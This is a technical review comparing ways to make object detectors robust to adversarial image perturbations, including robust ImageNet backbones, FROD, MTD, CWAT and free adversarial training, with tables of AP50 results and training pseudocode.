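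The size of the gain is hard to predict. For Faster R-CNN and FCOS, each additional point of ImageNet robustness came with roughly half a point of AP50 under A_cls. For DN-DETR, the first step, from ResNet-50 to the weaker ConvNeXt-T, added 8 points of ImageNet robustness but only 1.2 points of AP50 under A_cls and 0.2 under A_cwa. The second step added about half as much ImageNet robustness but raised AP50 by 3.1 points under A_cls and 3.3 under A_cwa. Li and colleagues report one score per combination, so it is unclear whether this pattern would hold across repeated training runs. Results from three backbones can support a ranking, but they are too few to establish a formula for how AP50 under attack rises with ImageNet robustness.

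The experiments also cover only small networks. If AP50 rises by half a point for each point of ImageNet robustness, a Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-L would score about 38 under A_cls, but this extrapolates far beyond the tested range. Performance is even less certain for the giant ViT in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). It beat the previous ℓ∞ record on ImageNet by 11.4 points, but that result is for classification, and a ViT doesn't produce feature maps at several resolutions as the backbones in these experiments do.

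### Spending more computation on the backbone

In these experiments, the backbone mattered more than the type of detector. With the same ResNet-50, the three detectors scored within 2.5 points of one another under A_cls. Replacing ResNet-50 with the better ConvNeXt-T raised their scores by 4.3 to 6.9 points.

Li and colleagues therefore tried moving computation from the head to the backbone. They added three blocks to the third stage of ConvNeXt-T, trained this deeper version adversarially on ImageNet, and made the detectors' other layers smaller. For Faster R-CNN, they narrowed the region proposal network and the head from 256 channels to 192. The whole detector then needed 19% less computation per image, although its measured speed hardly changed. Its clean AP50 rose from 55.4 to 56.5, and its AP50 under A_cls rose from 32.4 to 33.3. FCOS gained 1.6 points under A_cls, and DN-DETR gained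 0.8.

These gains are modest, and the experiment changed the backbone and the other layers together. Still, the result suggests that a developer with a fixed computing budget should consider a deeper robust backbone before a larger head. But a standard published backbone is much easier to use, since a modified one needs its own adversarial training on ImageNet.

### Encoders tested in 2025

Newer backbones often learn from unlabelled images through self-supervised learning, but this does not make them robust by itself. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared seven such backbones with an ordinary supervised one on PASCAL VOC segmentation. Under PGD, the self-supervised backbones scored between 12.7 and 13.2 mIoU and the supervised one scored 10.9. Under DAG and another strong attack, ALMA, all eight scored below 0.5.

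DINOv2, a widely used family of self-supervised vision transformers, is just as easy to attack. In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) trained a linear segmentation layer on top of several DINOv2 models. On ADE20K, these scored between 40 and 47 mIoU on clean images but less than 5 under PGD.

Their defence leaves the DINOv2 weights unchanged. A transformer processes an image as a sequence of vectors, one for each patch, and Pulfer and colleagues add ten learned vectors to this sequence. They train these vectors to keep the features of an attacked image close to the original features of the clean one. The added vectors raised segmentation scores under attack to between 16 and 26 mIoU, with almost no change on clean images.

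But the attacker in this test did not know about the added vectors and computed each perturbation against the original model, without using gradients through the defended network. Pulfer and colleagues call the attack white-box because the attacker had the model's weights. The perturbations were also milder than their ℓ∞ budget of 8 suggests, because a separate limit on image quality kept the typical change per colour value (the root mean square) below about 2.6. The results show some protection while the vectors remain secret, but they can't be compared with the detector scores above.

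### The risk of a public backbone

An attacker can download a public backbone. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, tested how much this helps the attacker. Their attack uses PGD to alter an image so that the backbone's features move as far as possible from the original ones. It needs no access to the finished network, its training data or the image's label. Across 352 classifiers built on public backbones, it beat a strong attack that sends many queries to the classifier, and it often came close to a white-box attack.

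Those tests used ordinary backbones and covered only classification. Li and colleagues provide some evidence on robust backbones in detectors. They computed perturbations on one adversarially trained detector and tested them on another. Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T scored 36.3 AP50 when the perturbations came from an FCOS with the same backbone, but between 41.0 and 42.6 when they came from detectors with ResNet-50. For DN-DETR with ResNet-50, sharing a backbone changed the score by only one or two points.

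An attacker who knows which backbone a detector started from could therefore train a substitute and attack that instead. White-box scores, such as those in the table, already cover this risk because they are measured against an attacker with full access to the detector. The risk matters most to developers who rely on keeping their detector's weights secret.

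## Normal training on a robust backbone

The simplest way to use a robust backbone is to load its weights and train the detector as usual, but the resulting detector is almost as easy to attack as one with an ordinary backbone. In the clearest published test, AP50 under attack was 0.01 with an ordinary backbone and 0.59 with a robust one. Keeping most of the backbone fixed and updating its normalization statistics raised AP50 under attack to about 20, although a stronger attack might lower it. On clean and naturally corrupted images, a robust backbone makes little difference to accuracy and sometimes lowers it.

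### Clean accuracy

Salman and colleagues used the default settings of Detectron2, a widely used detection library, and changed only the backbone's starting weights. On VOC, the best robust backbone gave 53.87 AP and the ordinary one 52.80. On COCO, the corresponding averages over four runs were 40.07 and 39.80. In networks trained to outline each object as well as box it, the robust backbone raised the AP of the outlines from 36.92 to 37.08.

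The comparison slightly favours robust backbones because it sets the best of several against a single ordinary one. Salman and colleagues tried twelve robust backbones on VOC and three on COCO. Even if all the backbones were equally good, the best of twelve would usually score slightly higher than the ordinary one by chance. The COCO gain of 0.27 points is larger than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 0.1), but the choice of ordinary weights affects the score just as much. An ordinary ResNet-50 from a different release, the one that best suits Detectron2's settings, scores 0.07 points higher on COCO than the best robust backbone.

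The backbone that most improves clean accuracy may resist only very small perturbations. In Salman and colleagues' classification experiments, the best ℓ2 training budgets for two datasets of tiny images were 1 and 3, but most of the other datasets did better with budgets about ten times smaller. Yamada and Otani likewise found that clean performance on COCO and ADE20K fell as the backbone's training budget rose.

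### Natural corruptions

Yamada and Otani fine-tuned whole networks from ResNet-50s adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5. They used Mask R-CNN (Faster R-CNN with an extra output for object outlines) for COCO and UPerNet for ADE20K. On corrupted ImageNet images, the backbone with a budget of 0.1 lost the smallest share of its accuracy, but the networks fine-tuned from it lost the largest share on both datasets. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial pretraining does not help robustness carry over to detection and segmentation.

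Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that how well a backbone handles corruptions on ImageNet does not predict how well the finished network will handle them. Among the four, the networks with more adversarially robust backbones lost a smaller share of their performance under corruption. But they also had lower clean scores, and a detector that loses a smaller share of a lower score can still be worse. This happened in another of Yamada and Otani's experiments, where lowering the fine-tuning learning rate reduced the share of AP that a COCO detector lost under corruption but also reduced its AP on both clean and corrupted images.

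Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) also found in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* that improvements in a classifier fade during fine-tuning. They trained a small and a large version of EfficientDet, a one-stage detector, from three kinds of ImageNet backbone: ordinary, AdvProp and Noisy Student. AdvProp trains on clean and attacked images together to improve accuracy and keeps separate normalization statistics for each. Noisy Student adds noise and extra data. For the larger detector's backbone, AdvProp had raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points and cut a standard measure of error on corrupted images by 6.1 points.

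After up to 300 epochs of training on COCO, these advantages had largely disappeared. Detectors with the improved backbones performed about as well as those with the ordinary one, and sometimes worse, on both clean and corrupted images. Chen, Xie and colleagues instead added attacked images to the detector's training. The larger detector's AP rose from 51.3 to 51.8 on clean images and from 31.4 to 33.7 on corrupted ones. Neither this study nor Yamada and Otani's shows how a normally trained detector with a robust backbone performs under attack.

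### A plain swap under attack

*FROD* (Awais, Zhuang et al., 2023) trained RetinaNet on VOC from an ordinary ResNet-50 and from a robust one, leaving all other settings at the defaults of its detection code. These defaults retrain three of the backbone's four stages and keep its batch normalization fixed. The attack was A_cls with 10 PGD steps and ε = 8.

Replacing the ordinary backbone with the robust one lowered the detector's AP50 on clean images from 64.8 to 59.6 and raised its AP50 under attack only from 0.01 to 0.59. Awais and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, the usual term for a network losing an earlier ability while it learns a new task.

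A stronger attack could only lower the 0.59 score, so the result does not depend on the attack's strength. But it comes from one detector on one dataset, with a single score for each backbone. Most of the evidence for the broader claim that normal training erases robustness comes from experiments with classifiers.

### Why normal training erases robustness

Normal training computes the loss only on clean images. Two sets of weights that give the same outputs on those images have the same loss, even if only one is stable under small perturbations. Nothing in the objective preserves the stability that the backbone acquired on ImageNet.

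Normal training also tends to reduce the backbone's robustness. Ordinary networks get some of their accuracy from faint patterns that predict the class well on clean images but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Adversarial training reduces a network's reliance on these patterns. Once training no longer includes attacks, using the patterns lowers the loss again, so gradient descent shifts the weights back towards using them.

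Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *CARTL*, a method for fine-tuning robust classifiers, describe the effect in terms of how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. If layer i can increase the size of a change by at most a factor Λᵢ, then for a network with L layers

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2 \le \Lambda_L \cdot \Lambda_{L-1} \cdots \Lambda_1 \, \|x - x'\|_2$$

Small increases in each layer's factor compound. If fine-tuning raised every factor by 5% in a 50-layer network, the bound would be multiplied by 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11. The bound is only an upper limit, and the real amplification may grow much less, but modest changes to many layers could undo a backbone's robustness.

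Chen, Hu and colleagues measured the loss of robustness by fine-tuning two robust classifiers on clean images of a new dataset. They moved one from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 (both sets of tiny photographs) and the other from CIFAR-10 to SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They froze the early layers, retrained the rest and attacked the resulting classifiers with 100 steps of PGD. Retraining the last few layers raised both clean and robust accuracy, because a classifier has to recognise an image before it can resist an attack on it. As they retrained more layers, clean accuracy kept rising, but robust accuracy soon began to fall and became negligible.

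*Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) had already found that the robustness of classifiers lies in their feature-extracting layers. Its experiments reset the last layers of robust CIFAR classifiers and retrained only those layers on clean images. Robustness did not drop as long as retraining was limited to the final layers, and it rose slightly when only the last batch-normalization block and the classification layer were retrained.

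Freezing the features does not guarantee robustness, however. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) froze all the features of a robust classifier and retrained only the final linear layer on clean images. Clean accuracy improved, but robustness fell by more. Robust features differ in how stable they are, and training on clean images does not favor the most stable ones. In a detector, normal training has to build the whole feature pyramid and head, which contain far more new layers.

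### Freezing most of the backbone

FROD stands for "free robust object detection". Awais and colleagues call the basic method free because it takes no longer than normal training. It modifies the plain swap by retraining at most one stage of the backbone and updating the batch-normalization statistics.

To choose how many backbone stages to retrain, Awais and colleagues tried zero to four on VOC. They report that each additional stage raised clean AP50 and lowered AP50 under attack, and they recommend retraining none or one. This agrees with the classifier experiments, except that retraining a little of the backbone did not increase robustness at first, perhaps because a detector's new layers already provide enough capacity to adapt to the task.

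Freezing the backbone also helps against natural corruptions. Yamada and Otani froze several backbones and trained only the rest of the network on clean images. Noise cut a COCO detector's AP by 36% with an ordinary ResNet-50, but by 16% with a ResNet-50 trained on heavily distorted ImageNet images. For segmentation on ADE20K, the losses were 49% and 20%. The robust backbones were trained with data augmentation, not adversarial training, so these results support freezing in general but do not measure resistance to attacks.

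### Batch normalization

Batch normalization rescales each channel of a feature map so that its values have a standard centre and spread:

$$\hat{z} = \gamma \, \frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau}} + \beta$$

Here z is a value in the channel, μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, γ and β are a learned scale and shift, and τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the layer computes μ and σ² from the current batch of images and keeps running averages of both, which it uses at test time.

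Detection code usually freezes the batch normalization layers, so the detector keeps their averages from ImageNet. It does this because large images take up so much memory that a batch often holds only a few, and statistics from so few images are noisy. *Group Normalization* (2018) reports that fine-tuning batch normalization with two images per batch lowered a COCO detector's AP by about 6 points compared with freezing it.

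Awais and colleagues found the opposite for a robust backbone. With the statistics frozen, their detector's AP50 was 64.1 on clean images and 10.2 under attack. Updating the statistics raised these scores to 67.1 and 20.3. Better overall detection explains little of the gain under attack, because the detector kept 30% of its clean AP50 when attacked, up from 16%. They used four images per batch, which may have been enough to avoid very noisy statistics.

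They do not trace the mechanism and say only that the statistics depend on the data. A simple case suggests how old statistics could do harm. Suppose a channel had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on ImageNet, but has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 on the detection images. The frozen layer still subtracts 0 and divides by 1. The next operation in a ResNet sets negative values to zero. If the values are normally distributed, and γ is 1 and β is 0, that operation removes about 31% of them instead of half, and the rest are larger. Any perturbation in the channel is also twice as large as it would be with correct statistics. The later layers were trained to be stable for inputs in a certain range, and they now receive inputs outside it.

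On classifiers, however, Chen, Hu and colleagues found that freezing γ and β made the fine-tuned model more robust with almost no loss of accuracy. Keeping the old μ and σ² also helped robustness but reduced accuracy. The results may disagree because the data changed by different amounts. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 contain similar tiny photographs, while VOC scenes are larger and more crowded than most ImageNet pictures. Awais and colleagues also compare only frozen with unfrozen layers. If unfreezing let γ and β train too, they could account for some of the gain.

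*TWINS* (2023) trains two linked networks, one with the pretraining statistics and one that learns new ones, but it does this for adversarial fine-tuning of classifiers. For a normally trained detector, the only direct evidence favours updating the pretraining statistics over keeping them. A developer should test both options under attack, especially if memory limits each batch to one or two images.

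### The imitation loss

Freezing limits how well the backbone can adapt to detection. To allow more change, Awais and colleagues keep a fixed copy of the original robust backbone and penalise the trained backbone for moving away from it:

$$L_{imi} = \sum_{l} \| f^{\,l}_{\theta}(x) - f^{\,l}_{\theta'}(x) \|_p$$

The sum runs over the stages l, θ are the weights of the backbone being trained, θ′ are those of the fixed copy, and p sets the norm. The detector's total loss includes this term multiplied by λ. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes an earlier "no-forgetting" method for classifiers with a similar aim.

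The imitation loss did little in normal training. With λ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the detector scored between 9.3 and 9.9 under attack, about half the basic method's score without this loss. Awais and colleagues do not say how many stages they retrained in this experiment, so the comparison may not be exact. But the loss has a clear weakness in normal training because it compares the two backbones only on clean images. The backbones can produce nearly the same features on those images and still react differently to a perturbation.

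*CARTL* addresses the same problem earlier, during the backbone's initial adversarial training. Chen, Hu and colleagues penalize differences between the features of a clean image and its attacked version at the last layer that will stay frozen during fine-tuning. When fine-tuning, they limit how much the retrained layers can amplify a change. This step needs no attacked images, and the method improved inherited robustness by up to about 28% at the same accuracy. However, the evidence covers only classifiers, and the method requires a specially trained backbone instead of a published one.

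### Adding adversarial training at the end

Awais and colleagues get their best results by adding some adversarial training. The longer version of their method, FROD-DAT, trains normally for 30 epochs and then on attacked images for the remaining 20. Each attack takes a single gradient step, so it needs much less compute than PGD. In this second phase, the imitation loss compares the two backbones on attacked images, so it can preserve the original backbone's response to a perturbation.

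This version scored 64.8 on clean images and 25.2 under A_cls, and training took 1.91 times as long as normal. Compared with the basic method, it gained 5 points under attack and lost 2.3 on clean images. The late adversarial phase probably accounts for most of the gain. With that phase included, the score under attack stayed between 22.4 and 23.5 as λ varied from 0.1 to 1. Awais and colleagues report no run with λ at zero, which would show whether the imitation loss helps at all.

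The loss used to create the training attacks mattered more. Training with attacks on the classification loss gave 25.2 AP50 under A_cls, against 21.6 for attacks on the box loss and 21.2 for attacks on both. Awais and colleagues suggest that classification attacks work best because the backbone's original training used only those. A_cls is also a classification attack, which gives training with classification attacks a further advantage.

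Starting the adversarial phase later improved robustness up to epoch 35, with little gain after epoch 30. This is surprising because a later start means less adversarial training. One possible cause is a known failure of single-step training, in which a network learns to resist the single-step attack but not PGD.

### How FROD compares with earlier methods

Awais and colleagues compare their detectors with CWAT and MTD-fast (a quicker version of MTD), which both train the detector adversarially. The one-step column below refers to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes each colour value by the full budget in a single step.

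| Training on VOC, ε = 8 | Clean AP50 | A_cls, one step | A_cls, 10 steps | A_reg, 10 steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, ordinary backbone | 75.2 | 16.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 1× |
| MTD-fast | 46.6 | 31.1 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 2.78× |
| CWAT | 51.3 | 32.5 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 13.47× |
| FROD | 67.1 | 49.8 | 20.2 | 35.8 | 1× |
| FROD-DAT | 64.8 | 53.4 | 25.2 | 41.9 | 1.91× |

In Awais and colleagues' own results, the free version scores lower than CWAT under 10-step A_cls, with 20.2 against 22.4 on VOC and 12.1 against 14.2 on COCO, although they write that it outperforms CWAT in robustness. FROD does come close to CWAT under attack, with much higher clean AP50 and far less training. FROD-DAT scores higher than CWAT, by 2.8 points on VOC and 1.1 on COCO.

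"Free" refers only to training time. FROD's clean AP50 is 8.1 points lower than that of the ordinary detector in the table. That detector scores 10 points higher on clean images than the ordinary one in the plain-swap experiment (75.2 against 64.8), although both are normally trained RetinaNets on VOC. The settings must have differed, so freezing and batch normalization may not account for the entire rise from 0.59 to about 20.

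The comparison with earlier methods is uncertain too. Li and colleagues note that previous work had tested MTD and CWAT only on SSD. Awais and colleagues label all the results in their table as RetinaNet, but the score of 22.4 for CWAT matches the one Dong and colleagues reported for an SSD, so they may have taken it from earlier work. On COCO, Awais and colleagues list an ordinary detector at 45.1 on the stricter AP metric, but Chen, Xie and colleagues measured only 35.6 for RetinaNet with a ResNet-50. The 45.1 could be an AP50 score in the wrong column or a score from another detector.

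A larger doubt is whether the attack was strong enough. Awais and colleagues give its budget and number of steps but not its step size, the setting that had made RobustDet look robust. Going from one step to ten lowered CWAT's score by 10 points and FROD's by 30. After drops this large, an attack with more or smaller steps may well lower the scores further. Li and colleagues retested MTD and CWAT with smaller steps and both held up, but the retest did not include FROD.

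Two other checks are more encouraging. Perturbations computed on a Faster R-CNN left FROD-DAT's RetinaNet at 57.6 AP50, while a direct attack reduced it to 25.2. If the defence had worked by making its gradients useless to an attacker, the transferred perturbations might have done more damage than the direct ones. FROD-DAT also works on a second type of detector, raising Faster R-CNN's score under attack from 16.9 with the free version to 25.0.

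No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments. Until someone attacks a FROD detector with more and smaller steps, 20 AP50 is best read as an upper limit on the robustness that a detector has kept from its backbone after normal training.

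## Adversarial training of the whole detector from an ordinary backbone

The older way to make a detector robust is to start from an ordinary backbone and train the whole detector on attacked images. On VOC with ε = 8, this raises AP50 under A_cls from almost zero to about 20, but lowers clean AP50 by about 20 points. The two best-known methods, MTD and CWAT, change the loss used to create the training attacks. Under a stronger test, neither did clearly better than training on attacks against the detector's ordinary loss.

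That simplest version, plain-loss training, uses the detection loss L_det both to create the attacked images and to update the weights.

### MTD: attacking classes and boxes separately

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, treat detection as two tasks, classification and localization, that share a backbone. They attacked a normally trained SSD using one task's loss at a time and measured accuracy on both tasks before non-maximum suppression. Attacking either loss reduced accuracy on both tasks. But the two losses' gradients with respect to the image differed in size and often in direction.

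Suppose that increasing one colour value slightly would raise the classification loss by 1 and lower the box loss by 2. An attack on the combined loss would decrease that value. This harms the box prediction but makes the object easier to classify. Zhang and Wang argue that such conflicts weaken adversarial training, so their method, MTD, never takes an attack step on the combined loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\bar{x} \,\in\, S_{cls} \cup S_{loc}} L_{det}(f_\theta(\bar{x}), y, b)$$

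S_cls contains the images within the budget that maximise the classification loss, and S_loc contains those that maximise the box loss. For each training image, the algorithm does the following:

1. Add random noise within the budget.
2. Take one gradient step of size ε on the classification loss.
3. Starting again from the noisy image, take one step of size ε on the box loss.
4. Compute L_det for both attacked images and keep the one with the higher value.
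5. Update the weights to lower L_det on that image.

If both searches were exact, plain-loss training would find images at least as harmful as MTD's, because it searches the whole budget and MTD searches only part of it. MTD's advantage would therefore have to come from its images being more useful for training, even though they are no more harmful.

Zhang and Wang's experiments appeared to show such an advantage. They trained SSDs on VOC without a pretrained backbone. Plain-loss training gave 38.7 AP50 on clean images and 18.3 under A_cls, while MTD gave 48.0 and 29.1. Training on classification attacks alone gave 46.7 and 21.8.

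### CWAT: balancing objects and classes

MTD still adds up the losses of all the objects in an image. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, point out that one object, or one common class, can dominate this sum, so that the attack barely affects the others. Their method, CWAT, limits each object's loss and then averages within each class:

$$L_{cwa} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{j=1}^{n_c} \Big[ \min(\ell_{cls,j}, \beta) + \min(\ell_{reg,j}, \beta) \Big]$$

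C is the number of classes in the image, n_c is the number of SSD's default boxes that match objects of class c, and β is 6. Every class has the same weight, but within a class, an object that matches many default boxes still has more weight than one that matches few.

The limit β stops the attack from continuing to target objects on which it has already fooled the detector. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class, so it reaches the limit of 6 when p falls to about 0.25%. Below that probability, the limited loss is constant and contributes no gradient, so the attack follows the gradient from the other objects.

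CWAT uses this loss only to create the attacked images, then updates the weights to lower the plain loss. Chen and colleagues started from a normally trained SSD.

Chen and colleagues' results for class weighting were mixed. On VOC, a version with the limit but without class weights scored 22.9 under A_cls, slightly above CWAT's 22.4. On COCO, CWAT scored 14.2 and the unweighted version scored 10.0. They attribute the difference to the small number of classes in a typical VOC image. CWAT's protection also varied widely by class. Under the class-weighted attack on VOC, its AP50 ranged from 3.3 for cows to 43.5 for cars.

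### The three losses under a stronger attack

Li and colleagues took detectors already trained normally on VOC and retrained them with all three methods. They then tested them with 20 PGD steps of size ε/4, the same attack that defeated RobustDet. The Faster R-CNNs had a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Training on VOC, ε = 8 | Faster R-CNN: clean | A_cls | A_reg | A_cwa | SSD: clean | A_cls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
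| Normal | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 76.2 | 1.3 |
| Plain loss | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 | 54.8 | 20.7 |
| MTD | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 | 55.3 | 19.6 |
| CWAT | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 | 54.2 | 21.0 |

Under A_cls, the three methods differ by at most 0.9 points for Faster R-CNN and 1.4 for SSD. CWAT has no clear advantage even under A_cwa, which targets CWAT's own training loss. These differences are too small to rank the methods with only one score per detector.

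The ten-point advantage that Zhang and Wang reported for MTD disappeared because, with SSD, MTD scored lower than they reported (19.6 instead of 29.1) and plain-loss training scored higher (20.7 instead of 18.3). A stronger attack may explain the lower MTD score, but it cannot explain the higher plain-loss score. Clean AP50 for plain-loss training was also 16 points higher, so the original baseline was probably poorly trained, or was hurt more by starting from scratch.

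Li and colleagues write MTD's objective with a separate maximum for each object, while the original algorithm chooses one attack for the whole image. If their code follows their formula, they tested a variant of MTD.

For VOC, these results give little reason to prefer a specialized attack loss. Zhang and Wang found that attacking either task harms the other, so all three losses may produce training images with much the same effect. The evidence is less conclusive for COCO, where CWAT showed its clearest benefit from class weights and Li and colleagues used only the plain loss.

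Those experiments used a budget of 4 and compared ordinary with robust backbones. With an ordinary backbone, AP50 under A_cls was 18.6 for Faster R-CNN, 17.7 for FCOS and 18.4 for DN-DETR. Clean AP50 fell from 60.9–62.2 to 35.6–44.8. Small objects were affected most. On COCO's stricter AP, the same Faster R-CNN scored 4.1 on small objects and 15.5 on large ones under A_cls.

Other training choices can matter more than the attack loss. Li and colleagues ran plain-loss training on a Faster R-CNN that started from an ordinary ImageNet backbone instead of a detector trained on VOC. It scored 44.6 on clean images and 15.7 under A_cls, compared with 58.5 and 19.0 for the model in the table, which started from the VOC detector.

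Lébé and colleagues found an even larger effect when they trained SSDs with MTD against ℓ2 attacks. With batch normalization, as in the original method, the detector scored 46.6 on clean images and 7.5 under A_cls. Without it, the scores were 64.1 and 16.8. The two versions may also have used different optimizers, so batch normalization may not account for the whole gap.

### Training cost

The computation required for training depends mostly on how many backward passes (gradient computations through the network) the attack needs. MTD needs more passes than plain-loss training because it runs two attacks. Chen and colleagues count 23 backward passes per update for MTD with ten-step PGD: ten for each attack, two to choose between the results and one to update the weights.

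Free adversarial training, first developed for classifiers, avoids most of this extra computation. A single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the image, so the method updates the weights and the perturbation together. It repeats each batch several times, usually four, so the perturbation can build up, and makes proportionally fewer passes through the dataset.

Li and colleagues report that free adversarial training with the plain loss takes about as long as normal training. Measured in units of 12 epochs, their free version takes 2 units and the equivalent training with ten-step PGD takes 20.

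CWAT's fast version uses the same idea but needs two backward passes per update because its attack loss differs from its training loss. Chen and colleagues found it 3.19 times faster than MTD, a smaller speedup than expected from the 23 to 2 ratio of backward passes. Awais and colleagues measured training times of 2.78 times normal for MTD-fast and 13.47 times normal for CWAT, but the CWAT figure seems to be for a slower version, since they list seven extra forward and backward passes for it.

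If the losses give equally robust detectors, the plain loss is the better choice on cost.

### Why robustness stays low

Researchers have proposed three reasons why these detectors reach only about 20 AP50 under attack: too little detection data, a starting backbone that is not robust, and a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones.

None of these studies isolates the effect of too little data by training the same detector on datasets of different sizes. Li and colleagues did rule out a lack of training time. When they trained for up to ten times as long from an ordinary backbone, robustness improved slightly and then levelled off. More detection data may not be enough either. COCO has seven times as many training images as VOC, yet detectors trained on COCO still scored 7 to 9 points higher under A_cls when they started from a robust backbone rather than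 an ordinary one.

**A fragile starting point** is the explanation with the most direct support. With the optimizer and learning rate unchanged, replacing the ordinary ImageNet backbone with a robust one raised Faster R-CNN's score under A_cls on VOC from 15.7 to 29.0. However, this result doesn't fully separate this explanation from the previous one, because the robust backbone also benefits from adversarial training on more than a million ImageNet images.

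Li and colleagues suggest that small perturbations grow as they pass through the layers, so later layers have difficulty correcting errors that fragile early layers have amplified. They tested this on a ResNet-50 classifier trained normally on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They split the network into two halves with about the same number of parameters, then adversarially trained one half while freezing the other. Training the early half gave 38.6% accuracy under PGD, while training the later half gave only 9.9%. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 80.6% compared with 76.2%. The experiment shows that robust early layers are important, at least in a classifier. But adversarial training of a whole detector also updates the early layers, so the experiment doesn't explain why they remain fragile.

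**Conflict between clean and attacked images.** Dong and colleagues took an SSD trained with MTD, trained it a little further on one batch of images and measured how the loss changed on another. Training on clean images lowered the loss on other clean images but usually raised it on attacked ones. Training on attacked images usually raised the loss on clean ones, and by a larger amount.

They also compared the weight gradients from the two kinds of image, g₁ and g₂, using

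$$R = \frac{g_1^\top g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}$$

The negative values of R that Dong and colleagues found in some early layers are better evidence of conflict than the positive ones, because in those layers an update that helps with one kind of image harms performance on the other. They interpret any value far from zero as interference, but if R is positive, a small step that lowers one loss should lower the other too.

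These measurements show that a conflict exists in one trained detector, but not that it causes the low ceiling. RobustDet, which Dong and colleagues designed to remove the conflict, failed under a stronger attack, but that failure doesn't disprove the conflict. Starting from a robust backbone improves both clean and attacked scores. This is a better reason to doubt that the conflict sets the ceiling, and it shows that at least part of the loss in clean AP50 is avoidable.

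### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies still use detector adversarial training without a robust backbone. Lébé and colleagues combined MTD with SLipSSD, whose constrained layers cannot load ordinary pretrained weights. At an ℓ2 budget of 5, the combination scored 13.2 under A_cls, while an ordinary SSD trained with MTD scored 16.8. But the combination did better under attacks that were not used to train either detector, scoring 20.3 instead of 15.1 under DAG and 53.7 instead of 38.4 under TOG mislabeling. Limiting how much the network can amplify a change in its input may therefore make adversarial training less dependent on the training attack.

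Much of the other recent work concerns printed patches rather than small changes to the whole image. *PBCAT* trains against patches but starts from a robust backbone, while *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary one. *ARMOR* detects cars in aerial video, where the attacker puts a patch on a car's roof to hide the car. It uses only 780 training images and starts from a YOLOv3 detector already fine-tuned, without adversarial training, on a larger set of overhead car images.

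Wang and colleagues tried adversarial fine-tuning, including MTD, but found it "highly unstable", with bad results in every setting. They give no scores. The failure is consistent with the idea that adversarial training needs a lot of data, but MTD was designed for a different kind of attack, and they didn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

Instead of min-max training, ARMOR uses ordinary fine-tuning and then continues training on images in which everything outside the labelled boxes is black and each car has a patch of random pixels. Training on these images alone caused many false car detections in the background, so a final phase mixes in unmasked images.

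Wang and colleagues mainly measured the detector's average confidence that a car was present, with 0.50 as the usual threshold for a detection. ARMOR scored 0.92 on clean images and 0.62 when the attacker optimized the patch against the defended detector. The other defences in the main comparison scored between 0.14 and 0.30 under such attacks. Starting the patch from a different pattern reduced ARMOR's score to 0.48. These figures don't measure resistance to the whole-image perturbations used to test MTD and CWAT.

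Training on one kind of patch may not protect against another. *AdROD* (2026), a study of detectors for autonomous driving, compared two adversarially trained baselines. The one trained on attacks against people performed noticeably worse when both the object class and the patch type differed from those in its training.

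## Adversarial training that starts from a robust backbone

Adversarial training on VOC brings a detector that starts from an ordinary backbone to about 20 AP50 under A_cls. Starting from a robust backbone raises this to about 32 and halves the loss of clean AP50. But if the learning rate is too high, the detector ends up barely more robust than one that started from an ordinary backbone.

### The recipe

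Li and colleagues leave the detector's architecture and loss unchanged. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Load a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet, such as the ℓ∞ ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues.
2. Train the whole detector with free adversarial training, using each batch of images four times in a row (m = 4).
3. Update the weights with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.
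4. Give the backbone a tenth of the learning rate of the other layers.

*PBCAT* builds on this recipe and gives more detailed settings for COCO. The initial learning rate is 0.0001, so the backbone's rate, a tenth of that, is 0.00001. Training lasts 48 epochs, and the learning rate drops by a factor of 10 after epoch 40. Images have a shorter side of 800 pixels and a longer side of at most 1,333.

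### The free training loop

The loop below follows the pseudocode in *PBCAT* but leaves out the patches and adds the recipe's two learning rates. Here η is the learning rate of the new layers and δ is the perturbation.

```
load the robust backbone and add the new layers
δ ← 0
repeat (epochs / m) times:
    for each batch of images x with labels y and boxes b:
        repeat m times:
            L ← detection loss on x + δ
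            g_w, g_x ← gradients of L for the weights and the image
            backbone weights: AdamW step with g_w at rate η/10
            other weights:    AdamW step with g_w at rate η
            δ ← δ + ε · sign(g_x), clipped to the range −ε to ε
```

Suppose ε = 4 and training has just begun. The first time the loop uses a batch, δ is zero, so the detector learns from clean images. The same backward pass gives g_x, and the last line moves each value of δ to −4 or +4. On the second use, the detector learns from images under a one-step attack. The third and fourth uses each add another attack step, computed from the latest gradient. The loop then carries δ over to the next batch, where it matches the new images poorly until the first update.

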